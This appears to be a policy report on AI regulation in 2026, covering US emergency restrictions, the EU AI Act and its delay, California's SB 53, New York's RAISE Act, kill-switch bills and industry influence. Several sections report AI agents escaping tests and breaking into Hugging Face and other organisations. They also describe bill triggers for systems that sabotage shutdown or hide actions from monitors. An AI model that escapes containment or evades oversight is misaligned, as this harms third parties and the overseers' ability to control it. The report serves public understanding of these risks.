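The Atlantic Council also proposes requiring a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government suspends a widely used model. This would very likely have stopped the order, since nobody has publicly identified any harm that Fable 5 had done by 12 June. But it would also stop the government from acting in the cases that matter most. If a model can help someone shut down a power grid, the government should withdraw it before anyone tries, and this rule would make it wait for the attack. A finding of serious and imminent risk would be a better requirement. Another of the Council's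 proposals is that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI has made a written finding. That would still allow preventive action, and it might have changed the outcome, given what Anthropic reports of CAISI's opinion of the safeguards. CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director to do the job, and companies might share less with it if what they shared could get their products withdrawn.

If the government had notified Congress within 48 hours, the relevant committees would have had its reasons by Sunday 14 June. Members already knew about the order by then because Anthropic had announced it, but they lacked the evidence and were still asking for it four days later. Notice would have improved the debate in Washington without restoring the service.

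The Atlantic Council proposed that an emergency order should lapse after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence. That limit would have made no difference in this case, because the order would not have expired until 12 July and Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. It might matter if a government wanted to keep a model off the market for months.

The Center for American Progress wants court review of any restriction on a model, whatever law the government uses. Such a review could have changed the outcome if a judge had acted within days. The argument that access is not an export is strong enough that an early ruling might have gone against the government. But Legion LegalTech sued eleven days into an eighteen-day restriction. The Pentagon case also suggests that a ruling against one power leaves the others in place, since a judge rejected the supply-chain designation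 and the Commerce Department could still use export law. That is a good reason for review to cover every legal authority, as the think tank proposes. The think tank also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but Congress could hardly have done that in eighteen days.

Most of these remedies apply to orders, but OpenAI never received one. It held back GPT-5.6 for thirteen days because officials asked it to. A court had no order to strike down, and the request had no expiry date. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next model also has little reason to complain about such a request. A law meant to prevent a repeat of June would therefore have to cover requests as well, at least by making the government disclose them.

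## The European Union's AI Act and its postponement

The European Union (EU) has gone further than anyone else in governing AI by public legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, argued over the text for three years and adopted it in June 2024 as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually known as the AI Act. Anyone can look up which companies it covers, what they have to do and what officials may do to them, which was hardly true of the American order of June 2026. But the Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed one of the largest, days before it was due.

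### Duties on models and duties on uses

The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It puts separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models and on people who use AI for sensitive purposes.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models must also protect them against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

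The other set of duties depends on what the AI is used for, regardless of the model. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, policing, migration and the courts, along with AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must manage its risks, keep automatic logs, provide for human oversight and assess whether the product meets the rules, among other duties that the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists. If that company builds its software on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has the duties of a model maker and the company has the duties for high-risk uses.

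### The computing threshold

The stricter duties on model makers apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Officials cannot test every model for this, so Article 51 of the 2024 text starts by presuming systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

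A common rule of thumb is that the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters and the same data takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the stricter duties apply.

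Developers can calculate how much computation a model will need before they start training it. The Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold, but they don't need permission to continue training. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing one. This power to designate smaller models will probably matter more over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation, and a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold.

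### The code of practice

The Act does not specify how a company should show that it has assessed a risk properly. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to do this, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign still have the legal duties and must find another way to show that they meet them.

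The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it would accept, tests its models against that level and reports the results to the Commission. It also promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That promise is the closest the EU's rules come to a limit on building AI, but it is weak because the company both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether its model meets it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers similarly object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

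### Enforcers and fines

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities deal with most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model makers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. It has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety.

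The largest fine for a model maker is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion. For a banned practice, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, again whichever is higher, which for Alphabet would be about $24.5 billion.

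Actual fines would probably be much smaller. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which is about a tenth of what the AI Act would allow. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber big penalties in the first year, and thinks the worse risk for a business is having to stop using a system until someone proves that it complies.

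### How the high-risk duties slipped

Most of the high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk duties, in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

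The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the omnibus as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. The preamble to the law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives a more practical reason. The technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would check companies were both late, which made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected.

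Parliament accepted the delay but wanted fixed dates, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explained in March. One round of talks with the Council failed in late April, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* says they exempted machinery from double regulation after lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Duties on hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Duties on AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

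Civil society groups opposed the postponement. In November 2025 more than a hundred of them, along with trade unions, called the Commission's wider plans for digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the omnibus through the European Parliament, defended it in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release as a way to provide legal certainty by extending some deadlines while keeping the Act's structure.

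The practical argument for delay is reasonable, because a small company can hardly follow an unfinished standard. But some of the governments that voted for more time helped cause the problem by setting up their authorities late, which weakens the argument. The delay could also keep some systems outside the Act long after its duties begin. The Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. A hiring tool sold in mid-2027 could therefore escape for years if nobody redesigns it, though stricter rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

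But the omnibus did not postpone the duties on makers of frontier models, or the Commission's power to enforce them. It delayed protection against biased hiring software by sixteen months but took away very little protection against loss of control.

### Eleven months from Grok to a ban

The same omnibus also bans AI "nudifier" apps, and that ban moved much faster. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission opened an investigation into X in January under another law, the Digital Services Act. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the worldwide outrage over those images. Parliament added the ban to its version of the omnibus in March, the Council agreed in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

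That is about four months from the scandal to political agreement, and about eleven months from the scandal to a binding rule. If the new date holds, the duties on hiring software will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission's first proposal.

The comparison makes lawmakers look a little quicker than they were. Apps that undress people in photographs have existed since at least 2019, and lawmakers acted quickly only once the public noticed. They were also lucky that a bill to amend the AI Act was already going through Parliament, and that governments wanted it passed before August because it contained the delay.

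Still, this harm was easier to regulate than most. Victims could see what someone had done to them and show it to others. Hardly any company wanted to defend the product in public, and lawmakers could describe the forbidden images in a few paragraphs without waiting for technical standards. By contrast, people rejected by a hiring program seldom learn why, while the thousands of ordinary businesses that use such programs can say exactly what compliance will cost them.

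Loss of control has some features of both. Almost nobody would defend it, but there are no victims to point to until it happens. The ban is good evidence that European lawmakers can react within a year to a harm that, like Kurzweil's computer viruses, comes in many separate incidents, but it is little evidence of whether they can prevent a harm that has to be stopped the first time.

According to its preamble, the ban should also not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. It forbids them from offering a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. It also forbids people from using AI to make it. On the ban's first day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing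 to keep nudification apps off their services.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's powers over model makers began around the time that two AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. More than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Days later Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access.

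The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies had to explain their copyright practices and missing summaries of training data. Makers of some of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. On 11 September Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

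*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but these gave no overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

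KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not fined a model maker or ordered one to make changes over these incidents.

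The EU's access to new models has improved somewhat. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. ENISA had to wait until September for Anthropic's Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. The Commission gained the power to demand access in between, which may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have been more willing to give access.

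This looks slow compared with Washington, where officials took three days to get Fable 5 offline. Some of the delay comes from procedure that protects companies from arbitrary orders, and some may come from politics. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement, most of which have passed, would probably set the tone for years.

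### Whether the Act reaches training

Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It exempts research and testing done before a model is placed on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the law altogether.

The Commission disagrees, but its position is narrow. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, officials gain authority over a test only after its containment has failed, whereas anyone worried about loss of control would want them to have it before.

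A broader reading starts from Article 55, which requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument succeeds, officials could ask, before anything goes wrong, how a company contains its models. The argument would still be hard to use against a company that never offers the model in Europe, and lawyers dispute how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally.

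Neither reading lets the Commission stop a training run. The European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) allows it to require companies to comply with their duties, take measures to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could perhaps insist on better containment as a measure to reduce risk. Otherwise its leverage is commercial. A company that expects to lose its European customers has less reason to train a model, but it may still train one for customers elsewhere or for its own research.

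### What a public law provides

Companies and the public can contest the AI Act much more easily than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The companies knew their duties years ahead. Before ordering a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Lawmakers gave written reasons for the delay and voted on it in public, so voters who dislike it know who was responsible. Business lobbying got results in Brussels too, but opponents there could read the proposal and fight it for eight months, while in Washington Protect Democracy had to sue for the text of the framework.

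The law's enforcement is less open than the law itself. The Commission has not published its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic or their answers, and at first it would not say which advanced developers it had written to. Some secrecy is normal during an investigation, but it means outsiders cannot yet tell whether the AI Office is being thorough or timid.

The public also has less say over frontier models than over other things the Act covers. Someone whose picture ends up in a nudification app can complain to the authorities or go to court. Employees of AI companies can report violations anonymously, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its maker. But according to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model makers' duties. A person who thinks OpenAI has been careless with its agents therefore has no formal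 way to make the AI Office investigate.

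## American AI laws and the industry's influence on them

By autumn 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. In September, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States acted first, especially California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The companies fought some of these laws and helped rewrite others.

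### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. Before training a model, for example, a developer would have needed a working way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group instead (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). Wiener later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill.

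SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would face the EU's stricter duties and escape California's law altogether. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), such a company must:

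- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new or substantially changed model before releasing it, including the results of safety assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models;
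- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give employees a channel for raising safety concerns, and not retaliate against those who do.

The summaries on internal use are unusual because they give officials information about models that the public cannot yet buy. But the public does not see them. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill exempts both these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. SB 53 also does not let anyone stop a company from training or releasing a model. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold.

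The bill was originally tougher. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied. Late changes also reduced the number of employees covered by the whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

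### An escape the law did not cover

One of those amendments mattered within a year. SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told Pho that narrowing the law's scope had been a mistake. SB 53 likely did not apply because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. For people worried about loss of control, this is nearly backwards, because an escape that does no lasting damage is the kind officials still have time to learn from.

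In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other people's security. This would extend the law to the period before release. It would also make OpenAI's competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already promised to do, though the proposal may still be a good one.

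On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, in the state's biggest enforcement action so far. The suit does not rely on SB 53, under which nobody appears to have paid a fine. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found.

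Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The other remedies could hurt it much more. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a general consumer law will have restricted how a company develops its models, which the law written for frontier AI does not do. No court has ruled yet, and the state acted only after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

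### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the penalties and adopted California's revenue threshold to give the two states what Hochul called a "unified benchmark", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

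New York's final law covers the same models as SB 53 and requires much the same documents, including a published safety framework, a report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours in urgent cases. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a new university centre will help the office review their frameworks. California has no staff assigned to review what companies submit.

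New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot be enforced yet. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day as RAISE, and it does require outside audits.

### Federal attempts to overrule the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called pre-emption. Congress has considered pre-empting state AI laws three times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach pre-emption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a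 Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later.

The third attempt in Congress to block state AI laws offered federal audits in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would, for three years, block state laws on how developers build AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With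 Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that critics consider the power to regulate how AI is built the most important for safety. But SB 53 and RAISE use that power only to require documents, and the federal audits would go further than either. Someone worried about loss of control might reasonably accept the exchange if Congress passed both halves. Unions and several advocacy groups rejected it. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that states have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake".

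### The bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require published risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, and its duties would grow with the size of the developer. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). SB 53, RAISE and the EU's AI Act contain no such power. The power's value would depend on someone recognising the danger as imminent while the model is still in training, and the audits would have to help with that. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

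Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the triggers include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors or gains access to its own weights, as well as unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Any order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

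These triggers concern loss of control, so they would probably not have justified the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. That letter did not address loss of control, and the worry about Fable 5 was what people might do with it. The bill also covers only companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had never been released, and an escape involving only an unreleased model might fall outside the bill.

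Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He doubts that officials could use the switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks they would be more likely to misuse it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The events of June make Thierer's fear of misuse hard to dismiss. They also show that officials who lack a proper law may use a less suitable one.

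In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a different kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and that he wanted a committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay.

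### How an industry shapes its own rules

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want because a rule matters a great deal to a few firms and only slightly to each member of the public. The firms therefore take part in rule-making much more than the public does.

The most familiar way money influences AI laws is through lobbying and campaign donations, but it can also influence them without anyone asking for a favour. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times, and about half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. That gives a governor reason to hesitate over a strict AI bill.

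The industry's expertise is harder to replace than its money. Developers know the most about what their models do, and SB 53 and RAISE both depend on developers' own assessments of risk. Few legislators can check those assessments. Obernolte is a rare exception, with a master's degree in AI and experience founding a video game company (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). Companies also have better access to government than others do. The White House briefed a handful of them on its framework for reviewing models but refused to show the text to the public.

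The industry's least visible form of influence is control over how people describe the problem. If legislators come to think of AI as inevitable, they will discuss how to prepare for it and hardly consider whether to allow it, so the industry will not have to defeat proposals to prohibit it.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages, usually about three lines long, and grouped them by the ideas they expressed, a method called thematic analysis. She was looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up.

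Leach found three such beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the national interest. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Sam Altman spoke as though the only choice was between releasing powerful AI gradually and developing it in secret before releasing it all at once. Leach argues that this framing assumes the technology will be built and leaves only the timing open.

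Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen", he said, comparing the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. He also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that Blumenthal took the danger seriously but ruled out slowing AI down because he believed its development was inevitable. Blumenthal was one of the people who could have proposed a pause, so his prediction that none would happen can help to make itself true.

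The study shows that industry witnesses and senators talked about AI in similar ways. It cannot show that the senators got their ideas from the witnesses, and some of its evidence suggests otherwise. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing, two hearings before Dally did. Blumenthal dismissed a pause at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one. The study also cannot show how common a belief was, because Leach gives representative examples instead of counts. Nor can its thematic analysis show whether the belief is false. Blumenthal may have judged correctly that Congress would not pass a pause.

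Leach somewhat overstates the industry's dominance of the hearings. She writes that its representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses and places only eight solely in the technology industry. Five more have partial or past ties to it, including Bengio and a former OpenAI employee who appeared as an insider critic. She also dismisses much of what the companies say about AI's abilities as hype, which has become harder to defend since agents broke into Hugging Face by themselves.

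A comparison of what legislators said or wrote before and after the industry approached them would be better evidence of influence. The successive drafts of SB 53 come closer to that, because the Assembly's analysis records the weakening clause by clause. But some of the amendments may have been corrections that any competent critic would have suggested.

### The industry's case

Companies also make some good arguments against state AI laws. The most common is that the laws conflict. A developer that discovers an incident in 2027 must report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and it will need an outside audit for Illinois. In June Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the Obernolte draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The problem is small so far, because the California and New York laws share their thresholds and a company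 that meets the shortest deadline meets the others too. It could get much worse if thirty more states pass laws, and a single national law would be simpler. These are good reasons to pass a national law, but they don't justify cancelling state laws before one exists.

Rivalry with China comes up almost as often. American laws do not bind Chinese developers, so a rule that slows American companies might give the lead to a country that is less open and no more careful. Dally told the Senate that it had to weigh security and abuse against preserving the American lead. The argument is strongest against limits on training and has little force against a duty to publish a safety framework or report an escape, which takes a company with $500 million in revenue very little time.

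The industry also says that legislators do not understand what they are regulating. Paul's question about prescription software illustrates how a loosely worded law can cover products nobody meant it to. Thierer argues that a legal standard can become a "false baseline of safety", where companies do what the law requires and stop competing to do better. At the 2023 hearings, Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Altman asked Congress to exempt small companies and open-source researchers, and the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and RAISE largely do so.

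Precision regulation suits hiring software and medical devices. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because that happened during OpenAI's own tests rather than in a customer's use of a model. Legislators' ignorance also depends partly on whom they ask and what they pay for. The Obernolte draft would give CAISI, the government's own testing centre, $100 million a year so that officials would depend less on the companies for information.

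Not all American AI policy fits a simple account of industry capture. Politicians sometimes act without the companies' approval, as ninety-nine senators did when they voted against the freeze on state laws. Industry leaders also sometimes ask for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea, called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

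### The midterm elections

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation put money into the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies with different views of regulation.

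The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Those concerns could lead to many AI laws that do nothing about loss of control.

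The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Even without new laws, subpoenas can force companies and officials to hand over documents they have kept private. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. But any bill the old Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

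## How OpenAI and Anthropic have limited their own work

None of the governments described so far has stopped a company from training a model. OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has put off training its next model until January 2027. Both companies have therefore limited the building of frontier AI as well as its release, while the laws in the EU, California and New York hardly limit building. But the pauses were short, and each company decides when to start again.

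### Two weeks in August

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while it was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to a research model that only its staff could use. It immediately stopped frontier-model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then restarted them one by one as engineers secured them.

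On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "critical" hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even for a model the company never plans to release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar requirement.

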